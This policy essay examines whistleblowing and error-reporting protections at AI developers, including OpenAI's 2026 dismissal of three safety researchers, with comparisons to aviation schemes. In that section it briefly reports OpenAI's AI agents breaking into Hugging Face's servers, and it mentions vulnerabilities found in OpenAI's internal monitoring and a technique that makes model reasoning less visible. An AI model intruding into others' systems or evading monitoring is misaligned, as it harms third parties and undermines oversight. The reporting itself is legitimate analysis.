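| Time limits | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days | None |

OpenAI only "aims" to meet the first time limit, and extenuating circumstances excuse it from the second. It may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing some kinds of misconduct case, including retaliation.

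Suppose an engineer believes OpenAI is about to release a model with weak safeguards against biological weapons. The policy encourages the engineer to discuss this with colleagues first, because such questions often need a lot of technical context. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the engineer can go to the Compliance team, which consults subject experts. Compliance may take the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may instead conclude that the right people have already considered the matter and close the review.

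This is sensible because many disagreements about safety are about judgement, and an investigator looking for a culprit would not find one. But because the review checks how the company made a decision, it could find that everyone followed the procedure even if the safeguards are still too weak.

It is also hard for employees to tell which of the two tracks a report belongs to. Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is a safety concern, but an intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct. An engineer who discovers that a colleague skipped a required test may not know whether it was deliberate, and so can't tell whether reporting it will lead to an investigation.

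The word "intentional" is the closest the policy comes to protecting people who make mistakes themselves. An engineer who accidentally ran a cyberattack test with the wrong setting would not seem to have committed intentional misconduct. However, OpenAI does not promise to leave honest mistakes unpunished, and it excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, so a manager could still give the engineer a poor review.

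The rules on information do not make even this distinction. OpenAI lists mishandling restricted data, unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as examples of misconduct, without mentioning intent. Under the written policy, an employee who accidentally mishandles a document is therefore in a weaker position than one who accidentally botches a safety test.

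### Where staff can take a concern

Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the Compliance team manages. The company can send questions back through the line without learning who the reporter is, and says it cannot see metadata that would identify the reporter.

Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe there is a problem. The policy gives the example of telling California's attorney general that OpenAI has broken SB 53.

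These authorities are all government bodies. They do not include journalists, nonprofit evaluators or the independent expert organisation requested in the 2024 letter, although an appendix explains that EU law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances. In a web page introducing the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It forbids revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason.

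A researcher can therefore report a hidden danger to the attorney general without permission, but needs permission to share confidential details of it with an outside safety group. The rule is reasonable for a company whose designs competitors would like to copy. But the permission matters a great deal, because OpenAI's safety researchers regularly work with such groups, and the policy does not describe how to get it.

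### AIWI's assessment

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) finds that the new version at least partly meets eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the time limits, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the criticisms arrived, so it is unclear how much AIWI influenced the changes.

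AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives and the legal department. Reporters who disagree with an outcome have no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not commit to publishing regular figures on how the system is working, or to giving them to its board. AIWI also warned that American employment contracts usually let the company dismiss staff at will, so courts may not enforce the promise of non-retaliation beyond what the law already requires.

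AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53 and found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, yearly notices to staff or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders, though OpenAI may do these things in practice. Anyone can, however, use the anonymous line for concerns under SB 53, and AIWI took this as a sign that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered by that law. This may be too hopeful, because access to the hotline does not give an employee the right to sue, and a court would look at the employee's job.

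AIWI called its assessment preliminary and judged only the document. It advised staff to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious, and predicted that well-informed employees might avoid the channel if these gaps remained.

### How the dismissals became public

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, which is how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Wang was a program manager who helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

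In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of the software company Hugging Face. It then let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also took part in the investigation. METR published its findings in late August.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. Free Press Journal, summarising later reporting by The Wall Street Journal, writes that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source. In September, OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal,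 an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI dismissed the three researchers on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that day, reporting that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Its first version did not name them, but the newspaper added their names later, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", but it did not identify the information or the organisation.

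### The researchers' letter

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied publicly in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three oversight bodies: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had not told the press about their dismissals. They also denied being the source for The Information. They argued that the leak had damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to designs that people cannot monitor. That is a fair point about motive, but it can't establish who the source was.

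The three had different stories to tell about their own conduct.

Korbak says the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its internal rules as the work went on, and that he made every effort to follow the rules as they stood. He says close contact with METR was necessary to build trust. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his statement that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He says he received nothing in writing.

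Balesni was working with people at several companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which required frequent contact with outsiders. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By his account, OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

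Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not, and her inbox showed the executive's messages alongside her own. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing this email.

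The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its models, and to support open discussion between its staff and outside researchers. They also wanted clear rules for working with outside groups, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI responded on 9 October in a post quoted by CBS News, saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

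OpenAI also shared a memo from an unnamed research leader, which it said had gone to staff on 7 October, before the researchers published their letter. The leader wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns, and strongly agreed with the three recommendations.

OpenAI gave reporters slightly more detail. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, writes that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The second statement seems to imply that the evaluation work was at least part of the complaint, which would be consistent with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting.

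OpenAI may have good reasons to say so little. If the researchers did reveal a secret design, describing the design would spread it further, and employers facing a possible lawsuit rarely discuss individual dismissals. But the researchers can't rebut an allegation they have not seen. They also complained of internal rumours about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the matter with them. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns.

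### The Signal chats

The Wall Street Journal published a longer investigation on 22 October, which gave the most detailed account of OpenAI's suspicions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Journal reported that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the firings. Free Press Journal adds that the company suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs.

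Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence. Someone leaking secrets would want them, but so would a careful person who didn't want sensitive conversations stored on a phone. Deletion also leaves both the company and the sender worse off afterwards, because neither can show what the messages said.

Several important facts are still not public:

- what information OpenAI believes the researchers disclosed, and whether it caused any harm
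- which written rules each of them broke, and whether OpenAI had warned them before
- how many colleagues used Signal with outside researchers
- whether Wang opened other messages in the executive's account, as OpenAI's claim of repeated violations might suggest
- who made the final decision to dismiss them.

### Was the rule clear, and was the conduct normal?

OpenAI can cite its published policy. Since January 2026 it had told staff that using unapproved channels or disclosing information without authorisation was misconduct, so the researchers could hardly have believed they were free to share anything over any app.

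It is harder to tell what counted as authorised. The published policy refers to security rules and staff handbooks that may define this but are not public. Someone whose job is to explain an incident to METR is authorised to tell METR something, and the dispute is presumably over how much and by what means. If OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation, as Korbak says, he may have had to make some of those decisions without clear guidance. OpenAI has agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which suggests that it accepts the need for clear rules in future, but it has not conceded that the old ones were unclear.

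The result of Reason's substitution test would depend on whether another safety researcher in the same job would have acted the same way. The three say one would have. An investigator could check this fairly easily from how their teammates communicated with METR and other outside groups that summer. If most of them also used Signal, dismissing only these three for it would be hard to justify, though OpenAI says the case involved more than Signal. The researchers' claim about working norms would look much weaker if colleagues sent everything through approved channels.

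A common practice can still be dangerous, as with the doctors who skipped hand hygiene. OpenAI had good reason to worry about information security and might have needed to stop staff from using private messages for sensitive work. Under just culture, a company that finds a widespread bad habit would normally announce that the habit must end, then punish people who continue. OpenAI may have given such a warning in private.

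Wang's case differs because she says she reported her own mistake. If her account is complete, opening the email was what Marx calls human error, and the underlying fault was the IT department's failure to remove her access. An airline in the EU could not punish an employee on the basis of a similar report. OpenAI's policy would protect Wang from punishment for telling the executive, but not clearly from punishment for opening the email. But if she knowingly read emails not meant for her, promptly reporting one would not excuse reading the rest. OpenAI has not publicly described what it found.

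### Who judged, and could anyone appeal?

OpenAI's security staff questioned the researchers, and Korbak says he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. It is not known who else took part in the decision. Under the Raising Concerns Policy, investigators discuss their findings with departments such as personnel, then agree on any discipline with the appropriate manager. The company must check that whoever handles a report has no conflict of interest. However, the process includes no one from outside OpenAI and none of the employee's peers, whereas ASAP includes the pilots' union.

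An outside judge might have been especially useful here because OpenAI had conflicting interests. It had invited METR in and publicly promised more outside access, so it had reason to support staff who made such work possible. But outside scrutiny can also embarrass a company. In a separate three-week pilot that ended on 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR it had fixed those affecting live systems, but METR had not evaluated that claim. This doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to punish the researchers, but without an outside judge, staff have only the company's word that it did not.

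The policy provides no way to appeal, a gap AIWI had identified nine months earlier. The nearest equivalent was the letter to the board's safety committee, and whether the committee has examined the dismissals is not public. The researchers could sue, but whistleblower laws might help them only if they had raised their concerns with someone those laws recognise, such as a manager or a public authority, as well as with METR, which is neither.

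### The effect on colleagues

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned staff on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three are not neutral witnesses, but they had worked at the company until the week before they wrote this, and the research leader's memo suggests that management also thought staff needed reassurance.

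No one has published a measurement of the effect. A survey could measure whether OpenAI's safety staff still feel able to contact outside evaluators, and the Integrity Line's managers could compare the number of reports before and after 1 October. Reports might fall if staff are as frightened as the letter suggests. They might also rise if people moved their concerns from private chats to the official channel, which OpenAI would probably consider an improvement.

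The Dutch prosecution of controllers showed that an investigation can frighten other staff even if it ends without punishment. At OpenAI, colleagues saw the company examine personal phones and dismiss three people without publicly explaining what they had done. A researcher who doesn't know what is allowed may avoid outside groups altogether. But a company that ignored leaks could also lose its staff's trust, because people are less candid in internal documents if they expect to read them in the press.

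METR declined to comment on the firings. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use them as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to employees' access, and after the firings OpenAI said it would keep the promise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors in late October but had not given a date. Those assessors will need contacts inside the company, and the employees who take on Korbak's former role will want to know in advance what they may say.

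## The cases compared: what leads staff to report, and how far AI labs have it

The aviation schemes that drew a steady flow of reports protect people, at least partly, from punishment for their own mistakes. Most of them also involve someone besides the employer in receiving or judging the report. The AI laws and policies mostly protect only the act of reporting, and an engineer who reports inside the company depends on that company to judge their conduct. US hospitals each write their own rules, but the other cases compare as follows:

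| Scheme | Whom it covers | Protection for own errors | Who receives reports | Who judges conduct | Staff's part in the rules | If someone breaks the promise | Feedback to reporters | Lessons shared between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in US aviation | Partial: FAA cannot use the report and waives penalties for inadvertent violations | NASA | FAA, then NTSB on appeal | Unions helped design it | Appeal to the NTSB | Returned strip, newsletter | Yes, through alerts and a public database |
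| ASAP | Airline staff in the programme | Yes, once the committee accepts the report | Committee of airline, FAA and usually union | The same committee | Union usually signs the agreement | Union can withdraw | Committee's decision | If the airline chooses |
| Danish law of 2001 | Aviation staff who report within 72 hours | Yes, from prosecution based on their own report | Regulator; at Naviair, safety investigators | Naviair for its own staff, courts for gross negligence | Controllers' association asked for the law | Authorities that disclose a report break the law | At Naviair, on receipt and after analysis | Yes, through the regulator |
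| Regulation 376/2014 | Staff, contractors and people named in reports | Yes, except for wilful misconduct and extreme carelessness | Employer or authorities | Employer; courts for crimes | Employer must consult them | Complaint to a national body | General information on analysis and follow-up | Partly, through official databases |
| Boeing's Speak Up | Employees | General promise, firmer at sites with an ASAP | Boeing | Boeing managers | Union, at ASAP sites only | Whistleblower law | Often none, the 2024 panel found | No |
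| Measure 8.3 of the EU Code | Anyone with information from work for a signatory | None | AI Office and other authorities | The company | None | AI Office may act under Article 55 | None promised | Not required |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Staff, contractors, job applicants and others | None | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Employer, then courts | Depends on national law | Courts can award compensation | Within three months | No |
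| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | None explicit | State or federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | Employer, then courts | None | Employee can sue; small state fines | Monthly at large developers, for internal anonymous reports | No |
| Anthropic's RSP channel | Staff who report in good faith | None | Compliance team, executives or, for some reports, a board member | RSO or another senior leader | None public | Complaint to a manager or People Partner | None promised | Only if Anthropic publishes them |
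| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Employees, contractors, interns | None explicit | Compliance team, other company channels or a government authority | Investigators and the person's manager | None public | OpenAI can discipline whoever retaliated | Within 30 days for misconduct, no time limit for safety concerns | No |

The schemes that worked had several of these features, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. The failures are more informative. The FAA's 1975 programme waived penalties, but pilots avoided it because reports went to the agency that could punish them. Boeing wrote just culture into its policy but let managers investigate reports, and many employees distrusted the reporting portal.

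Swedish controllers, by contrast, had no legal immunity, yet they kept reporting after years of fair treatment. Staff seem to decide whether to trust their employer mainly by what has happened to their colleagues. Where that record is missing or bad, they need a law, a union or someone outside the organization to report to before they will trust the employer. AI developers are mostly in this position. Their policies are new, and many people in the industry will remember OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers better than its policy.

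AI developers also lack a good way to learn from one another's mistakes. In 1974, United's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA. An AI developer that discovers that a common testing tool gives misleadingly low scores has no equivalent of the ASRS for warning competitors anonymously.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Most AI developers have not published a full reporting policy. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not done so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found this was still true. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded to AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

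Google's code of conduct tells employees and the company's extended workforce where to take concerns, and includes a no-retaliation clause. For more detail, outsiders must rely on Google's answers to the institute's survey.

Meta has a public harassment policy and a whistleblower policy that only the people it covers can read. It told the institute that it is also writing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework, anonymously if the reporter prefers. These reports would all eventually reach Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, including any about their own decisions.

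xAI states publicly that its employees have whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a fuller policy that was not public.

The index names Microsoft, which it does not grade, among large companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. None of the graded developers does this. However, readers can learn little about Microsoft's AI teams from totals for such a large company.

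The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The institute also scores the quality of each policy from 0 to 10.

| Developer | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each score combines 29 items, such as whether the company protects former employees and whether it acknowledges reports within seven days. A company gets zero for any item on which the institute has no information, which makes progress hard to judge. Meta's score more than doubled, but Meta answered the survey in 2026 and not in 2025, so part of the rise probably reflects better disclosure rather than better protection.

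Some individual scores are questionable. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its hotline lets investigators send questions to anonymous reporters. Google scored almost as well as Anthropic, based largely on Google's own description of its policy. AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies that placed Google in the bottom three. The two assessments used different methods, but the difference in results is a good reason to want Google to publish its policy.

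OpenAI scored zero for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators. The score is harsh, because OpenAI's policy does protect reports to government authorities, but the policy does not protect confidential disclosures to private safety groups. The score looks more significant in hindsight, because four months later OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute that involved contacts with such groups.

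The institute is an advocate as well as an assessor, and its index includes an indicator for whether companies endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's broader finding that the largest developers have weakened important safety commitments. Weaker commitments may also affect whether staff report concerns, since an employee can hardly report a breach of a promise the company has withdrawn.

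None of the 29 items covers protection for staff who admit their own mistakes. One mentions "honest mistakes", but it refers to people who raise a concern in good faith and turn out to be wrong. A developer could therefore discipline every engineer who admits to making a mistake in a test and still get full marks.

A lab's rating can depend heavily on which document the assessor reads. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for "speak-up culture" because its safety framework referred to the Raising Concerns Policy without itself guaranteeing anonymity or freedom from retaliation. The policy, which dates from 2024, already offered an anonymous channel and promised not to retaliate. Neither this set of ratings nor the previous one measures how employees behave.

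### An invented example: a test with the wrong settings

Suppose a large Californian developer has published a safety framework that requires stronger safeguards if a model scores 50% or more on a test of laboratory work with dangerous viruses. An engineer runs the test, the model scores 38%, and the company releases it in the United States and Europe. Three weeks later, while preparing the next test, the engineer notices that the settings file had cut off the model's reasoning far too early. With the right settings, the model scores 57%. Nobody else has noticed, and the engineer tells a manager that afternoon.

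The existing texts would give the engineer the following protection:

- Under the EU Code, Measure 8.3 would not explicitly protect the report to the manager. If the engineer also wrote to the AI Office, it would cover that report but not the careless testing.
- Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, the engineer would have protection if European law applied to their job and they reasonably believed the company had breached the AI Act. Even then, it would cover only the report.
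- Under SB 53, the engineer is almost certainly a covered employee, because assessing catastrophic risk is their job. The law protects their report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic danger or that the company has broken the law, for instance by failing to follow its framework. Whether it protects them from punishment for the mistake itself is an open question.
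- At Anthropic, this could be a report of potential noncompliance with the RSP. The engineer would be safe from punishment for reporting, but not from a warning for the error.
- At OpenAI, Compliance would probably review the report as an AI safety concern, and the manager could still lower the engineer's rating.

Google and Meta promise non-retaliation in their codes of conduct, which would leave the engineer in much the same position.

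An aviation-style rule modelled on Regulation 376/2014 would bar the company from penalising the engineer on the basis of anything in a report made within, say, 72 hours of noticing the error. The exceptions would be deliberate misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk. The company could borrow from ASAP and let a small committee, including a member chosen by staff and another from outside the company, decide whether an exception applied.

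The rule would have to cover performance reviews and share awards as well as dismissal. A developer is unlikely to fire a skilled engineer over one wrong setting. A lower rating or a smaller share award is more likely, and either might lead the next engineer to correct the file without reporting the mistake.

The engineer would still have to help rerun the test, and the company could take them off testing until they had retrained, as Naviair could with its controllers. They would lose the protection if they had shortened the model's reasoning on purpose to meet a launch date. Managers might object that the rule would shelter someone who botches tests repeatedly. The ASRS partly addresses this, because a pilot cannot get a waiver within five years of an earlier finding of violation. A developer could similarly protect each honest report but move people who kept making serious errors to other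 work.

The company could correct the score, and investigators could use the engineer's report to check whether other engineers had copied the same settings file and whether earlier models had passed because of it. Without the report, they might not know where to look. They could also change the testing software to warn users when it cuts off a model's reasoning.

### Race pressure, shares and secrecy

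In this example, rerunning the test might force the company to withdraw a model while its competitors keep selling theirs. Airlines compete too, and grounding an aircraft is expensive, but their rivals have to follow the same safety rules. AI developers write much of their safety frameworks themselves and can relax them when a competitor moves ahead.

Some senior safety staff describe this pressure openly. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, the Anthropic team leader Samuel Marks says that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors keep companies building AI they consider dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, writes that employees with direct knowledge of the risks fear executives will choose profits over safety. If engineers expect management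 to release a model whatever the tests show, they may see little point in reporting a bad test. The UK CAA's warning about reports that lead to no action also applies here.

Share awards give staff another reason to stay quiet, because someone who loses their job may also lose unvested shares. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that staff can face social pressure too, since if all employees are rewarded when a model is released or the company's value rises, one person's report can cost their colleagues money. In aviation, a mechanic who reports a missing bolt rarely costs coworkers money.

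The sums at stake are exceptionally large. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was seeking a stock market value of close to $2 trillion, and OpenAI more than $1 trillion. Anthropic has since gone public. Employees who can sell their vested shares may feel freer to risk their jobs by reporting, while those waiting for large awards to vest have more to lose.

Secrecy makes it harder for engineers to find out whether a mistake is common. A pilot can read in *Callback* about other crews who entered the wrong altitude, but an engineer who discusses a failed test with a friend at another developer may be disclosing restricted information. An anonymous bulletin would also be harder to write than in aviation, because with so few frontier developers, an unusual technical detail could identify the company. But the invented settings error could happen almost anywhere, and a warning about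 it need not reveal how any model works.

The same review paper suggests ways to make staff more candid with outside reviewers, including credibly anonymous interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. The explanation would require very few resources. The three former OpenAI researchers asked for clear rules of this kind after they lost their jobs.

### Unions, licences and a neutral recipient

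Unions gave many aviation staff a reason to trust the rules. Unions helped design the ASRS, sit on ASAP committees and can leave a programme if an airline misuses it. Few people at frontier AI developers belong to a union. An engineer who doubts the company's promise not to retaliate usually has no representative to ask, and staff have no organised way to withdraw their cooperation if the company breaks that promise.

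Unlike pilots, AI engineers do not need a licence. This is partly an advantage, since no regulator can end their careers by revoking one, as the FAA can with a pilot's certificate. But it also means that a regulator has no penalty to waive in return for a report. Engineers mainly fear their employer, so an AI version of just culture would have to bind employers directly, as Regulation 376/2014 does. A licensed profession would also have its own standards of acceptable work, which assessors could use in Reason's substitution test. AI testing is changing so fast that two competent engineers might disagree about which settings are reasonable.

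AI also has no neutral body like NASA that collects reports from every developer. The AI Office comes closest in Europe, but it regulates the reporter's employer, so an engineer who likes their company may hesitate to send the office evidence that could lead to a fine. METR and Redwood Research have examined incidents and safety systems at developers, but only by agreement with the companies, and neither runs an industry-wide scheme for staff reports.

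Internal reports may end up with the company's legal department. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. AIWI also offers Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously question independent technical experts without revealing confidential information. This could help an engineer decide whether a problem is serious, but it cannot fill NASA's role, because experts without the confidential details cannot identify the fault and warn other developers.

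A company's structure also affects reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a 2026 reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both could be true for someone reporting a botched test. The report might sooner reach the people who can fix the model, but any delay would also set back those people's own work.

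### Disagreements with leadership

Many of the concerns AI staff raise do not involve a mistake. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described arguments over whether to release the most powerful new models, keep them inside the company or stop training new ones. Staff disagree about whether researchers can solve the control problems.

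Just culture was not designed for staff who object to a company's decisions. An ASAP committee can recommend a better checklist, but it does not decide whether an airline should fly at all. An engineer who opposes training a new model has no error to admit, so investigating who was at fault would be pointless. The engineer needs a way to put the argument before people who can overrule management, and a reply that gives reasons. Anthropic's internal feedback on draft Risk Reports, which eventually reaches the board, provides part of this.

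Both companies say they are willing to slow down. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic pointed to a recent training delay. Such decisions may reassure staff that objections can have an effect. But if a company uses one inbox for objections to strategy and admissions of error, its staff may see every report as opposition, which would discourage an engineer who only wants to correct a test score.

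### Evidence that AI staff do speak up

AI staff are often outspoken. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly supported parts of his criticism. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Few airlines would expect their head of safety to write this way about flying. In June, the Future of Life Institute knew of no publicly reported case of retaliation at Anthropic since mid-2025.

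Group statements are common too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown. Senior executives also signed it, so signing took less courage than it might seem. A letter on military AI is a better test of courage. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged Google and OpenAI to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the military.

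However, signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is easier than admitting to a mistake alone. The signatories were also criticising decisions made by governments and executives. Such criticism may even improve a researcher's reputation among colleagues, whereas admitting to a careless test does not.

Demand for researchers should make dismissal less frightening. Fortune (2026) reports that Google has given some DeepMind researchers stock awards that vest faster, to stop competitors from hiring them away with enormous pay packages. People with such offers risk less by angering their managers. Demand protects famous researchers much better than junior engineers, contractors, or people whose visas depend on their jobs. It also helps less if staff think none of the few companies doing this work would hire them.

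Leaks are harder to interpret. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Their willingness to speak is encouraging, but they chose journalists and hid their names. Some may have tried internal channels first, and others may have had a complaint about company strategy that internal channels were unlikely to settle.

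### What AI staff tell researchers

There is still little good survey evidence on whether AI staff feel safe reporting problems. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares.

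These reasons fit the working conditions described above, but the 82% figure is weak evidence about frontier developers. "AI workers" could include people at companies that only build products on someone else's model. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so a person who once said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim would count among the 82%. The survey may also have attracted people who were already worried, since 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities.

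AIWI has also anonymously surveyed insiders at frontier developers, though it does not say how many. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's whistleblowing procedures. If the company published its policy, nobody would have to ask. Others suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or even that it was a trap.

A better survey may come from AIWI and Coventry University, which have invited employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to answer questions about the concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies respond. The survey is anonymous, and respondents do not have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, it includes small questions that only insiders at such companies should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not intend to rank the companies, and no results appear to be public yet.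 Without a comparison between companies, the survey could describe the industry's problems but not show whether stronger policies go with greater trust.

### How to measure a reporting culture

A developer could start by surveying its staff to find out whether its policy works. The Future of Life Institute suggests a standard of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The result can mislead if frightened employees don't answer or don't believe the survey is anonymous. The wording matters even more, because many engineers might feel free to criticise a product launch but not to admit an error. The survey should therefore also ask staff what they would expect to happen if they reported that they had run a test wrongly. A company-wide average could hide a single frightened team, though publishing results for very small teams might identify people.

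Report rates measure what people do, but the company should divide the number of reports by the number of staff or tests, or the figure will rise whenever the company grows. Even then, a high rate can mean more openness or more mistakes, as Edmondson found in hospitals. AI developers are unusually well placed to tell which, because they can often rerun a test.

Suppose independent reviewers rerun 200 randomly chosen evaluations and find serious errors in 20, of which staff had already reported five, or 25%. If a similar check a year later again finds 20 errors and staff had reported 12, the share has risen to 60%, which is good evidence that staff have become more willing to report. With so few errors, a small change could be due to chance. Staff may also report more because they know someone will check, though the company would still benefit from hearing about the errors sooner.

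The company could also count how many reports concern the reporter's own work. If 40 people report problems in a year and only one describes their own mistake, the company probably has a channel for complaints but no real reporting culture. However, some engineers will describe their own error as a software fault, and they will often be partly right.

One measure of whether management responds to reports is the action rate, the share of reports that led to a change in the company's tests, software or safeguards. A company could easily inflate this rate by counting every reminder email as an action or by dealing with trivial reports first. Some reports also deserve no action because the reporter was mistaken. It is more useful to check whether the same problem comes back and whether the reporter received an explanation.

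What happens to people who report may persuade their colleagues more than any other measure. Besides publishing the figures AIWI wants on departures, retaliation and satisfaction, the company could compare these people's ratings, promotions and share awards with those of similar employees who made no report. Worse outcomes would not prove retaliation, since people who report may already be unhappy or have better offers elsewhere. The comparison could also miss subtle exclusion, and it would leave out people who report anonymously, who may be the most frightened.

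Any follow-up check by OpenAI would come within weeks, but a manager can wait until the next annual review to retaliate. The institute's standard is at least 12 months of monitoring. In June 2026, the institute gave all nine developers zero for this and zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so such figures are evidently not too sensitive to release.
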